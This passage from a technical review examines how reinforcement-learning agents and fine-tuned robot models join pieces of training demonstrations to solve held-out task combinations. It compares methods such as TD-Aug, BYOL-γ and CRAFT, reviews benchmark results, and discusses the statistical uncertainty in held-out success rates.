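The agent could keep to familiar arrangements by moving every box to the adjacent quarter before taking any further. Carrying each box straight to its target is quicker, but it leaves boxes in diagonally opposite quarters, which never happens in efficient training runs. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the agent's runs and found that more of the failures involved unfamiliar states as the number of boxes rose. Temporal-difference learning joined two routes almost perfectly when the states were familiar, so the score of 0% does not mean that it cannot join them.

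The other task, Few-to-Many, is a closed test of generalised stitching. In one version with three boxes, one box always starts on its target during training, so the agent only has to move two. In the test it has to move all three. The Monte Carlo methods CRL and C-learning did well, scoring only a little lower in the test than in training. DQN had almost no gap between its training and test scores. A Monte Carlo version of DQN did badly, probably because it explored too little.

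CRL failed the one-box Quarters test but did well in Few-to-Many, although the agent can solve both without leaving familiar states. The difference may be due to how much of each test task is new. In Few-to-Many, once the agent has delivered one box, the rest is an ordinary training task. In Quarters, every test goal is in a part of the grid that the agent never had to reach from that start during training. CRL may even have learned to avoid such goals, because states in the opposite quarter would mostly have appeared in training as random examples of states that did not follow the current one.

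### Why the studies disagree about scale

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also enlarged the critic, the network that estimates values, from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. This narrowed the gap between training and test scores for both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between these methods. Ghugare and colleagues had found that a larger network made no difference, but the two results do not contradict each other because the experiments have very little in common.

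The researchers enlarged different networks. Ghugare and colleagues added layers to a policy that copies recorded actions, but extra layers do not add unseen pairs to its training loss. A critic can receive some training on such pairs. In the DQN tests, for example, half of the relabelled goals were random states, which need not come from the same run.

Ghugare and colleagues trained offline, on fixed recordings, while the agents in the box tests learned online, from 500 million steps that they collected themselves. Nothing stopped these agents from picking up the box that was already on its target, so their detours could have included some of the pairs that the test was supposed to hold out. Recordings from policies that stay in their regions cannot include held-out pairs, even if there are ten times as many recordings.

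The type of task may matter most. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the larger critics only on Few-to-Many, where most of the Monte Carlo methods already did well, and not on Quarters, where temporal-difference learning had its clearest advantage. Their results are good evidence that a larger critic helps when the states are familiar and the new task is a slightly longer version of the old one, but weak evidence that size can replace temporal-difference learning when a route has to change direction halfway. The missing experiment is to train a larger Monte Carlo critic on fixed recordings with held-out pairs.

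### Training on imagined goals

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for offline goal-conditioned learning, some of which test stitching. In the maze datasets for stitching, no training run covers more than four cells, while the test goals can be much further away. A run this short cannot contain the whole route to a distant goal, which prevents the problem with D4RL. In the largest maze, the agent may have to join pieces of about eight runs. These tests therefore hold out longer routes as well as new pairings.

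*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) used these mazes to test TD-Aug, a method that generates new goals for behavioural cloning. TD-Aug extends relabelling to any number of switches. It trains a network to predict where the agent might end up, instead of looking for a nearby state in another recording.

The network takes a state s and an action a and generates a possible future state. Let M(· | s, a) be the distribution of these states. It should satisfy

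M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)],

where P gives the probability of each possible next state, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, and E is an average over both. In words, the network returns the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise returns a prediction made from the next state. This is temporal-difference learning with whole states in place of values, so predictions can pass between runs that meet in a hallway, as values did in the opening example.

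In half of the training examples, TD-Aug then replaces the recorded goal with a generated one. The policy learns to take action a in state s when its goal is a state it could reach after that action, possibly along a path that spans several recordings.

Long routes are hard to learn this way because a high γ leaves very little real data in the training signal. In the mazes, Lawson and colleagues set γ to 0.998, which corresponds to looking 500 steps ahead on average. Only 0.2% of the signal would then come from recorded next states, and the rest from the network's own predictions. They therefore also train the network on recorded states from further along the same run, and start its predictions from those later states. With their settings, recorded states make up about 20% of the signal. This biases the network towards what happened in single recordings.

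The equation also requires a′ to be drawn from all the actions the different experts take in s′. In the mazes, Lawson and colleagues instead use the next recorded action. In the five-state example this would prevent the join, because every recording that reaches state 3 from state 2 then goes up to state 5. Using the recorded action works better in a maze where two runs follow the same corridor before they part, because their actions there are similar and the network can combine what follows. This form of TD-Aug therefore needs recordings that overlap, at least briefly, in both states and actions. For manipulation tasks, the researchers trained a separate network to suggest the next actions, which removes this restriction.

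The table shows success rates for a simulated ball in four mazes. One maze contains teleporters that send the ball to a random exit.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 55% | 26% | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| Cloning with generated goals from single runs | 70% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 37% |
| Cloning with goals from a step-by-step model | 94% | 51% | 0% | 40% | 46% |
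| TD-Aug without the later recorded states | 96% | 40% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| TD-Aug | 99% | 97% | 54% | 66% | 79% |
| Quasimetric RL | 88% | 89% | 54% | 2% | 58% |

The most useful comparison is with the second row, whose network also generates goals but learns only from what followed in single recordings, so its goals rarely require a join. This network raised the average by only six points, so most of TD-Aug's gain must come from the joins rather than from more varied goals. Goal relabelling with groups of nearby states, the earlier method of Ghugare and colleagues, averaged 50%.

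Quasimetric RL, in the last row, builds stitching into its distance estimates. It requires the distance from s to g to be no more than the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g, for any w. It matched TD-Aug in the giant maze but almost always failed with teleporters, where one action can lead to very different places. Although it succeeded in the large mazes, a similar constraint made CRL worse in the box tests. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the constraint didn't help there because every move in their grid takes equally long in both directions.

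TD-Aug's gains are less clear with camera images as input. In two mazes with the four-legged robot, it averaged 56% success, compared with 45% for ordinary cloning and 29% for a version of cloning that first compresses each image into 50 numbers. The fair comparison is with ordinary cloning, which gives a gain of 11 points. CRL also scored 56%, and HIQL, the method that proposes its own subgoals, scored 69%.

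For manipulation, Lawson and colleagues built new datasets in which each recording contains a single action on an object, such as moving one cube or pressing one button. The test tasks require several such actions. With these datasets, cloning succeeded in 13% of trials and TD-Aug in 52%. Cloning succeeded in 44% when trained instead on OGBench's original recordings, which contain longer sequences of actions.

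Generated goals also helped CRL when Lawson and colleagues used them to train its critic, raising its average success in the ball mazes from 4% to 36% without a larger network. When a Monte Carlo method seems to lack capacity, part of the problem may therefore be that it was not trained on the right pairs. But CRL did much better in the image mazes even without generated goals, so its failure in the ball mazes does not show that Monte Carlo methods always need them.

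### Changing the representation

Another approach keeps the same goals but changes how the network represents them. Suppose one run goes from s to w and another from w to g. If g has nearly the same representation as w, a policy given g at s will first head for w, which the first run trained it to reach. From there, it can follow the second run to g.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) train for this generalisation with BYOL-γ, described in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. While the policy learns to copy actions, its encoder also learns to predict the representation of a state a random delay later in the same run, so states that tend to follow one another end up with related representations. The method assumes that runs meet at some point, but it does not need to find that point or generate new goals.

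BYOL-γ did better with its random delay than without it. It averaged 35% over eight OGBench tasks, while a version that predicted only the next state averaged 26%, the same as plain cloning. A representation trained with temporal-difference learning averaged 32%. A contrastive representation, trained by pulling together states from the same run and pushing random states apart, averaged 27%. It may do worse because training only ever pushes two states apart if they never occur in the same run, even when they lie on a route that could be joined together from different runs.

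These averages probably overstate BYOL-γ's advantage somewhat, because the researchers tried four weights for the extra objective on each task and reported the best, while plain cloning has no such weight to choose. Every method succeeded less often once the goal was more than four cells away, the length of the training runs. BYOL-γ's success rate fell most slowly, but it never reached the most distant goals in the giant maze. Similar representations seem to help more with one or two joins than with eight.

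### Asking for the best recorded outcome

In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give the policy the estimated probability of reaching the goal after each recorded action as an extra input. A second output of the network learns to predict the highest such probability available in the data for a given state and goal. At test time, the policy receives this predicted maximum and returns the corresponding action. Training is more stable than with temporal-difference learning because no estimate relies on an estimate for the next state.

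The explanation of why this produces stitching has a gap. Its five-state example, which is like the earlier one, assigns a probability of 1/2 to reaching the goal after going up. That is correct for the pooled policy, which can switch experts halfway, but the network learns from single recordings, and the goal never follows either action in any of them. Counting gives both actions a probability of 0, so picking the highest value favours neither. The method therefore depends on the network giving similar states similar values, which requires enough overlap.

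On the datasets of Ghugare and colleagues, the method improved both the Decision Transformer and RvS in all the ball mazes and beat goal relabelling, most clearly in the larger mazes. Lei and colleagues also observed that relabelling often produced routes through walls, as one would expect from a distance measure that ignores walls.

They also compared the methods on six of the D4RL mazes, where the scores add up to at most 600. Their method scored 316, against 126 for the Decision Transformer and 432 for IQL, a temporal-difference method. Most of the test pairs in those mazes are not new, so the remaining gap to IQL is only weak evidence about performance on held-out combinations. The same caution applies to *QHyer* (2026), a later method that also gives the policy an estimated value. Part of its evidence for stitching is an example route in a D4RL maze, where both QHyer and IQL reached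 the goal.

### Planning with generated subgoals

A planner can also make the joins during the test, as ZALT does with its map of hubs. Some planners generate short pieces of a route and chain them together. The end of each piece must match the beginning of the next, so the recordings must overlap closely enough for the network to learn what a plausible join looks like. A network trained only on short runs may also fail to generate a first piece that leads towards a distant goal.

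*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates intermediate goals for a policy to follow. On OGBench's stitching tasks, it did much better than policies without subgoals in most environments, though the result depended on how strongly the final goal influenced the choice of subgoal. HIQL did better in some mazes with a four-legged or humanoid robot, probably because its value estimates can carry information about the goal from one recording to another. A planner that learns only from single recordings lacks this information for choosing which of several plausible pieces leads to the goal.

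### Reusing a change in a new context

All these methods join pieces of a route in time. *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at combining a familiar movement with a new situation. For example, an agent has opened a drawer while a window was open, and must now open the drawer while the window is closed. The movement is the same, but the recordings may contain no state from which the agent can switch to a suitable route.

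Their method, CTA, represents a task by what has to change. If d(x, y) is the number of steps on the shortest route from x to y, the change from s to g is the function

α(s, g)(x) = d(x, g) − d(x, s),

which compares how far g and s are from every other state x. If the state of the window has no effect on the drawer, the function is the same whether the window is open or closed. In practice, the network learns a list of numbers φ for each state and uses the difference φ(g) − φ(s).

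CTA then estimates the value of a pair by multiplying two lists of numbers, one that depends on the current state and one that depends only on the change. This is the factorised table of Schaul and colleagues with changes instead of goals as columns. It can fill in the cell for "open the drawer" with the window closed if the data contains the same change in other contexts and a few numbers per row and column are enough to describe the table.

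CTA averaged 56.3% on eight OGBench manipulation tasks, compared with 39.6% for the next best method. That method used the same representation of change but did not multiply two separate lists, so the representation alone does not explain CTA's gain. However, these tasks use OGBench's ordinary recordings, and many of the tested combinations may have occurred in training.

Kim and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. In a scene with a drawer and a window, they removed every recording that directly solved any of three combinations of context and task, and then tested the agent on those combinations. CTA succeeded in 94% of trials and another method in 87%. These figures include detours that avoid the held-out combination, such as locking the window, opening the drawer in that familiar context, and unlocking the window again. When only direct solutions were counted, the gap was wider, with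 CTA at 73% and the other method at 45%.

The method relies on cleanly separating what has to change from what does not. If the open window blocked the robot's arm, the same change would need different movements, and the factorised value could be wrong. Kim and colleagues expect little benefit in mazes, where hardly anything varies except the agent's position and joining routes remains the main problem.

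## Tests with robot arms and pretrained robot models

Most of the policies in the earlier experiments learned nearly everything from the demonstrations. Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model, which is pretrained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, on demonstrations from their own robot and tasks. Because the pretraining data already includes many objects, instructions and movements, the model might handle new combinations even when the demonstrations overlap very little.

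In tests from 2026, pretraining helped robot models handle unseen combinations, but they still had trouble. Models fine-tuned on four separate cube–plate pairs usually failed on the other twelve. The best model fine-tuned on 70 overlapping tasks handled new pairings about as well as familiar ones, but it mostly failed when a task had a new structure, such as moving two objects instead of one.

### Crossing demonstrations on a real arm

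Robots could join pieces of demonstrations before these large models existed. In 2020, the Stanford AI Lab tested a method called Generalization Through Imitation on a real arm with two kitchen tasks. In one, the robot moves bread from a covered container to a plate, and in the other, from the table to an oven. Both tasks have the robot put the bread in a green bowl along the way. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task in less than an hour.

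In the method's first stage, one network learns which camera images tend to follow the current one, and a controller learns the actions that lead to a chosen image. Every ten steps, the robot draws a new short-term subgoal at random. Some demonstrations continue from the bowl to the plate and others to the oven, so the robot sometimes switches routes at the bowl. In the second stage, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning trains a new policy on the robot's own runs, using the last image of each run as its goal. This policy took bread from the container to the oven, which no person had demonstrated.

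As in the five-state example, the two tasks have different starts and goals and share only a state along the way. The second policy is not strictly zero-shot, because it trains on the robot's own practice runs, which can include the new combination. The first policy had no such practice, but it chooses its destination at random. The lab showed example runs without success rates, so we know the joins can work on a real arm but not how often they do.

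Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026), in *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks*, search directly for ways to join parts of different demonstrations. They summarise each demonstrated movement as a series of regions, connect the regions in a graph, and look for a path from the new start to the new goal. In their example, the method uses demonstrations of three tasks to solve two new tasks. They also prove that the resulting motion converges to its goal, which behavioural cloning does not guarantee.

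### When the picture predicts the task

Yang and colleagues, in *Same Scene, Different Task*, first tested four models that other groups had fine-tuned and released. The models had learned ten tasks in one scene from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. In six of the tasks, the robot puts an object somewhere, such as the wine bottle on the rack. These six involve three objects and five destinations, which make 15 possible pairs, so nine pairs had no demonstration among these tasks. The researchers tested each model on five of these nine pairs, with 150 trials per pair.

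| Model | Success on six seen pairs | Success on five held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |

In many of the failed trials, the models completed the wrong task. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack, as in the demonstrations. In 38.4% of its held-out trials, π0.5 completed a demonstrated task with the right object and the wrong destination. π0 more often made the opposite mistake, completing a task with the right destination and the wrong object in 48.8% of trials. Even with an empty instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove in one trial and put the bowl on the plate in another.

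Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to a vision shortcut, in which the policy relies on the image instead of the instruction. If the image is usually enough to predict the expert's next action, the policy can fit the demonstrations while making little use of the words. The researchers do not rule out other causes. In some trials where the robot completed no task, for example, it had failed to grasp the object.

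The overlap between the fine-tuning tasks does not explain which pairs worked. The demonstrations show both the wine bottle and the bowl being placed on top of the cabinet, so by the chain rule the bottle is linked to the bowl's other destinations, the plate and the stove. The cream cheese has only one demonstrated destination, which it shares with no other object. Yet π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88.0% of trials and the bottle on the plate in none. Pretraining may have supplied links that the fine-tuning data lacked, but five pairs are too few to tell.

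### Four pairs with nothing in common

For a more controlled test, Yang and colleagues built a simulated table with four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each same-colour pair, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and held out the other 12 pairs. A second set of tasks adds a button and uses two colours for each kind of object. Only the all-red and all-blue tasks have demonstrations, and the other six are held out.

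The cube–plate demonstrations follow the diagonal pattern. Wang and colleagues' policy, which was trained from scratch, failed with this pattern. No two of the four pairs share a cube or a plate, so the chain rule can't determine any of the 12 missing cells in the task table.

Every scene contains all the cubes and plates, and the demonstrators performed all four tasks from the same 50 starting scenes. The policy therefore cannot infer the task from the first image and needs the instruction to choose a cube. But once the robot is holding the blue cube, every demonstration continues to the blue plate, so the policy can then ignore the instruction without making errors on the training data.

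In the simulated test, each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so a held-out task requires the robot to carry a cube into another quarter, which no demonstration shows. Some failures may come from this unfamiliar movement as well as from the shortcut.

### Borrowing an action from another demonstration

To counter the shortcut, Yang and colleagues developed CRAFT, a training method that uses counterfactual pairs. Each pair keeps an image from a demonstration but changes the instruction to a combination the expert never showed. For example, the image shows the robot holding the blue cube, and the new instruction asks for the green plate. No recorded action fits this pair, because the action recorded with the image leads to the blue plate, and the actions that lead to the green plate come from runs where the arm was somewhere else.

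CRAFT solves this by separating what the robot should do from where things are. The model produces a state representation from the images alone and a skill representation from the images and the instruction. The skill representation should contain only the current skill, such as "place on the green plate". The part of the model that generates actions receives these two representations and no other information from the images or the instruction.

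To train on the example pair, CRAFT finds a demonstration in which the robot places the green cube on the green plate. It combines the skill representation from the counterfactual pair with the state representation from that demonstration, and trains the model to produce the demonstration's action, which is correct because the state comes from the same demonstration. This step adjusts only the skill representation, so the model learns to associate the words "green plate" with the same skill whichever cube the robot is holding. In the test, the model combines this skill with the robot's actual state.

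Other counterfactual pairs change only a later step. For instance, the colour of the plate should make no difference while the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, so the recorded action is still correct and CRAFT uses it as the target.

All the models in this test generate actions by flow matching. Let x be a noisy version of a recorded action, u the correction that the model should predict for it, and v the correction that it does predict. Let z be the state representation and k the skill representation. For a training example i and a borrowed demonstration r, the counterfactual loss is

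E‖v(xᵣ, zᵣ, k′) − uᵣ‖² + E‖v(xᵢ, zᵢ, k″) − uᵢ‖²,

where k′ comes from a pair that changes the current skill, k″ comes from a pair that changes only a later step, and E is an average over examples.

Another loss makes the skill representations reusable. It replaces the skill representation of example i with one from another run, j, and measures the resulting error,

eⱼ = ‖v(xᵢ, zᵢ, kⱼ) − uᵢ‖² / σᵢ,

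where σᵢ adjusts for the size of the correction. The error should be small if run j shows the same skill and large if it shows a different one, so the loss is

−log [ exp(−e_same/τ) / (exp(−e_same/τ) + Σ exp(−e_other/τ)) ].

Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.1 and compare one run of the same skill with three runs of other skills. If the errors are 0.1 for the same skill and 0.3 for each of the others, the skill loss is 0.34. If all four errors are equal, it is 1.39. The total loss is the sum of the ordinary flow-matching loss, the counterfactual loss, and 0.03 times the skill loss.

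CRAFT also requires each recorded moment to be labelled with the skill it belongs to. A separate vision-language model provides these labels by marking where one skill ends and the next begins. The robot does not need the labels during the test.

The method works only if the correct action does not depend on later parts of the instruction, which rules out tasks like those in Wang and colleagues' two-object family. CRAFT also requires every task to have the same order of operations.

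### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table compares CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same demonstrations.

| Tasks | Model | Ordinary, seen | Ordinary, held-out | CRAFT, seen | CRAFT, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and plate | π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| Cube and plate | π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 64.3% |
| Cube and plate | GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |
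| Cube, plate and button | π0.5 | 100.0% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 62.6% |
| Cube, plate and button | π0 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| Cube, plate and button | GR00T N1.7 | 97.7% | 1.1% | 99.3% | 31.9% |

A robot that chose at random and moved without error would complete 6.25% of the cube–plate tasks and 12.5% of the button tasks. Five of the six ordinary results are below these rates, even though the same policies almost never fail on the seen tasks. The unfamiliar movement between quarters cannot be the main obstacle, because CRAFT did much better with the same demonstrations.

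Fine-tuning π0.5 with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised its held-out success on the cube–plate tasks from 8.4% to 46.3%. Full fine-tuning changes every part of the model, while LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters in the vision-language part. π0.5 therefore seems to have some relevant ability from pretraining that full fine-tuning largely destroys. LoRA made little difference to the other two models, which stayed below 3%.

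Another method directly strengthens the effect of the instruction by training a second policy without instructions and exaggerating the difference between the two policies' predictions. This raised π0.5's success rate from 46.3% to 66.5%. The improvement supports the shortcut explanation, because the instruction evidently had some effect that was too weak to determine the action. But the method never brought π0 above 7%, and it often lowered π0's success on seen tasks.

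CRAFT needs both kinds of counterfactual pair. For π0.5 on the cube–plate tasks, held-out success was 14.7% with only the pairs that change the current skill, 0.4% with only the pairs that change a later step, and 84.2% with both. Pairs that change a later step cannot work alone here. Placing is the last step, so these pairs occur only while the robot is picking up a cube and never train it to choose a different plate.

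Some combinations remained much harder than others. In the button tasks, GR00T N1.7 succeeded mainly with a red cube, blue plate and blue button, or with the colours reversed. The plate and button match in colour in both cases, as they do in every demonstration. GR00T may have learned to switch colours after picking up the cube but not after placing it. Each of the six held-out tasks contains exactly one seen pair, so the number of seen pairs could not have predicted which tasks would be harder.

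All the held-out scores in simulation are somewhat optimistic. For each method, Yang and colleagues tested six versions saved during training and reported the highest held-out success rate, so the same trials were used to choose the version and to score it. Each figure also comes from a single training run. These choices could not plausibly explain a difference as large as 84.2% against 8.4%, but they could affect comparisons between similar methods.

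The real-arm test used π0.5 and the same four-by-four arrangement of cubes and plates. The model was trained on 20 demonstrations of each same-colour pair and none of the other twelve pairs, and the researchers ran five trials of every pair. CRAFT and ordinary fine-tuning each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the same-colour pairs. On the other twelve pairs, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials and ordinary fine-tuning in 9. In one example, both versions picked up the blue cube when told to put it on the green plate, but the version with ordinary fine-tuning took it to the blue plate.

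### New pairings and new structures

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on a much more varied set of simulated tasks. The single-arm training set has 70 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Every scene also contains objects and destinations from other training tasks, so a model can't tell from the image alone which task to do. π0.5's success fell sharply when it received random instructions instead of the correct ones.

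The test includes 20 new tasks composed of familiar parts. Twelve combine these parts in a new way within a familiar structure, such as putting the apple on the plate when training paired the apple with the tray and the cheese with the plate. The other eight have an unfamiliar structure. Four require the robot to move two objects, although it moved only one in each training task. The other four require it to open a container, put something in and close it again, although in training it never opened and closed a container in the same task.

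Each model had 50 trials per task. The last two columns are averages of the published success rates for individual tasks.

| Model | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar structure | New tasks, unfamiliar structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained from scratch | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0 design without robot pretraining | 30.7% | 29.3% | 0.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 43.8% | 3.0% |
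| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 65.3% | 18.8% |

The models did almost as well on new combinations with a familiar structure as on combinations they had seen. The seen and new groups contain slightly different mixes of tasks, but the result holds for π0.5 when tasks of the same type are compared. On tasks that only require moving an object, it succeeded in 71.0% of trials with seen combinations and 69.5% with new ones. On tasks that require opening a container first, it succeeded in 54.1% with seen combinations and 57.0% with new ones.

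The same model, fully fine-tuned on four same-colour pairs, had failed on more than 90% of trials with new pairings. A plausible reason for the difference is that MESA's training tasks overlap more. The apple appears only with the tray, but the peach goes on both the tray and the cutting board, and the orange on both the cutting board and the plate, so these pairings link the apple to the plate indirectly. MESA also has many more tasks and more varied scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

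However, π0.5 failed when asked to put both the fish and the garlic in the pan, a task with an unfamiliar structure. Separately, it put the fish in the pan in 72% of trials and the garlic in 78%, and both were training tasks. If the two steps succeeded independently, it would manage both in about 56% of trials, but it never did so in 50 attempts. Extra chances to fail explained most of the drop on longer lists in Oh and colleagues' experiment, but they cannot explain this one. A more likely cause is that every demonstration ended after the first object, so the model never learned to go on to a second.

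π0.5 did better at opening, filling and closing a container, with an average of 33% against 4.5% for moving two objects. Here the demonstrations do meet. One kind of training task ends with an object inside an open container, and the other passes through that state before the robot closes it. The model may therefore have joined the two at a shared state, as the bread robot did at the bowl. The microwave was an exception, with one success in 50 trials.

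A version of π0 without robot pretraining starts from the same vision-language model but has not trained on π0's large collection of robot data. Pretraining on that data raised success by 12 to 15 percentage points on both the training tasks and the new pairings, so it improved performance in general without changing the gap between the two, which was already close to zero. In a separate test, π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task consistently beat π0 with 100.

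Adding more tasks of the same kind did not help further. Wilcox and colleagues added 736 tasks with new pairings of objects and destinations, with 10 demonstrations each, and kept the number of training steps the same. Success on the 20 composed tasks went from 27.5% to 28.8% for π0 and from 46.7% to 45.6% for π0.5. The extra tasks used the same actions as the original 70, so they did not add the missing structures.

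A two-arm version of the benchmark also included GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that had seen none of the benchmark's demonstrations. It used camera images to choose target positions for the grippers. On the composed tasks, it succeeded in 34.7% of 150 trials, close to the fine-tuned π0.5's 37.5% of 750. It was better at moving two objects, succeeding in 6 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 150 for π0.5. But its median thinking time was 13 times as long as the robot's movement time, so it was too slow to control a robot at normal speed.

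### Unseen in which data?

In all these tests, a combination counts as "unseen" if it is absent from the fine-tuning demonstrations. Few researchers can check whether it was also absent from the pretraining data, which may include thousands of hours of robots and people handling everyday objects. Putting a coloured cube on a plate, for example, is a common robotics exercise, so it may have appeared in that data.

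This uncertainty affects high scores more than low ones. If a combination was in the pretraining data, that should help the model or make no difference, so failures after ordinary fine-tuning are still good evidence of poor generalisation. The comparison between CRAFT and ordinary fine-tuning is also sound, because both start from the same pretrained model. A high score from a single model is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the combination in pretraining.

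The company Physical Intelligence acknowledges this problem in *π0.7* (2026), its report on the successor to π0.5. The new model's success rate was often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The company notes that "determining what is truly novel becomes difficult" at this scale, and that the model may be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. It argues that the difference matters little in practice if the robot does what the user asks. That is reasonable for someone choosing a robot for common household tasks, but a score that depends on what pretraining included may not carry over to less common tasks.

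In *Riemann-1.0*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on more than 200,000 hours of data, most of it video of people using their hands. They then trained it on four real-robot tasks, including stacking coloured cubes and putting dishes away, and tested it on new combinations of these objects. The model put a cube into a bowl or onto a plate in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for π0.5. When the instruction listed three such placements with particular colours in a fixed order, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and π0.5 in 3.

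Three independent placements with an 80% success rate each would all succeed 51% of the time, so the longer task seems to have been harder mainly because it had more steps. Performance did not collapse as it did on MESA's two-object tasks, perhaps because the four training tasks already required the robot to handle several objects in a row. Those four tasks did not include these combinations, but it is not known whether the pretraining data did. With ten trials per task, the two-trial lead over π0.5 is weak evidence that Riemann-1.0 is better at combining skills.

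Sun and colleagues also report 56.3% success on "Composite-Unseen", a group of simulated tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. They say they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's 50 target tasks, which include this group, so "unseen" refers to an earlier stage of training and the figure is not a zero-shot result.

*RoboCoach* (2026) is more explicit about what was left out. Its robots use separate expert policies for different skills, and the researchers excluded four longer sequences from both training and later coaching. They ran 20 real-robot trials of each:

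| Held-out sequence | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Setting a table and making tea | 13 |
| Pressing a green button and pulling a lamp cord | 3 |
| Placing shoes and closing a box, in a new order | 5 |
| Pressing buttons in reverse order | 7 |

A single vision-language-action model succeeded in none of the 80 trials. The separate experts did better but still failed in almost two thirds of trials. Reversing the buttons requires only one skill, so much of the difficulty must come from doing familiar things in an unfamiliar order. The exclusion covers only the project's own training and coaching, not any earlier pretraining.

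A combination can also pair a robot with a skill. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, study robots that must perform skills only other robots have demonstrated. They convert each demonstrated command into a target position for the tool, check which other robots can reach it, and use it to train those robots too. Like CRAFT, the method takes an action from another demonstration to supply training data for a missing combination. It improved transfer to robot-skill pairings without demonstrations, with three base models and in two simulators.

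Some laboratories now use general-purpose models to combine subgoals. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) starts from the observation that such models can control robots directly and can generalise better than vision-language-action models. It presents ZAP, a method that teaches small vision-language models to move a robot by having them practise simple tasks in simulation. ZAP reached 96.7% success on real-world tasks without any real robot data, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a simulated two-arm benchmark, ZAP scored 74.0% and GPT-6 Astra 72.2%. The tests included strategies absent from ZAP's own training, such as passing an object between arms in mid-air and delivering checkmate in one move. The pretraining data almost certainly included the rules of chess, so the new part was combining that knowledge with the robot's movements.

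*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) goes further and does not train a policy to connect the skills. GPT Astra controls a humanoid robot by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. No demonstration has to include the full sequence, because the model chooses each skill as it goes. The robot can still fail when one skill leaves it in a position from which the next cannot start, so the model receives the result of every action and can change its plan.

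## What a held-out success rate can establish statistically

ZALT succeeded on 10 of 18 held-out pairs. That result is exact for one trained agent in one maze, but it is much weaker evidence about other pairs, other mazes or a retrained agent. If the 18 pairs were independent draws from a larger set of tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 79%. But the pairs share starts, goals and doors, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

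### An interval for 10 of 18

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval for a success rate from k successes in n independent trials. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Result in the maze | Count | 95% interval |
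|---|---|---|
| ZALT, held-out pairs | 10 of 18 | 30.8–78.5% |
| ZALT, seen pairs | 13 of 18 | 46.5–90.3% |
| DQN+BC, held-out pairs | 1 of 18 | 0.1–27.3% |
| DQN+BC, seen pairs | 2 of 18 | 1.4–34.7% |

Robot papers often use the Wilson interval instead, which is slightly narrower. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

or 33.7% to 75.4% for 10 of 18.

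ZALT and DQN+BC attempted the same 18 pairs, so we can compare them pair by pair. Only the pairs that exactly one method completed help show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one. DQN+BC completed one pair. If ZALT also completed it, the split is nine to zero in ZALT's favour, and equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, with probability 0.4%. If ZALT did not complete it, the split is ten to one and the probability is 1.2%. ZALT's lead is therefore hard to attribute to chance if the pairs are independent.

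The gap between ZALT's own seen and held-out scores could easily be due to chance. If the two true rates were equal, a gap of three tasks or more would still occur about 49% of the time. Detecting a real gap of 17 percentage points in 80% of experiments would take about 130 seen pairs and 130 held-out pairs.

### What the 18 pairs are a sample of

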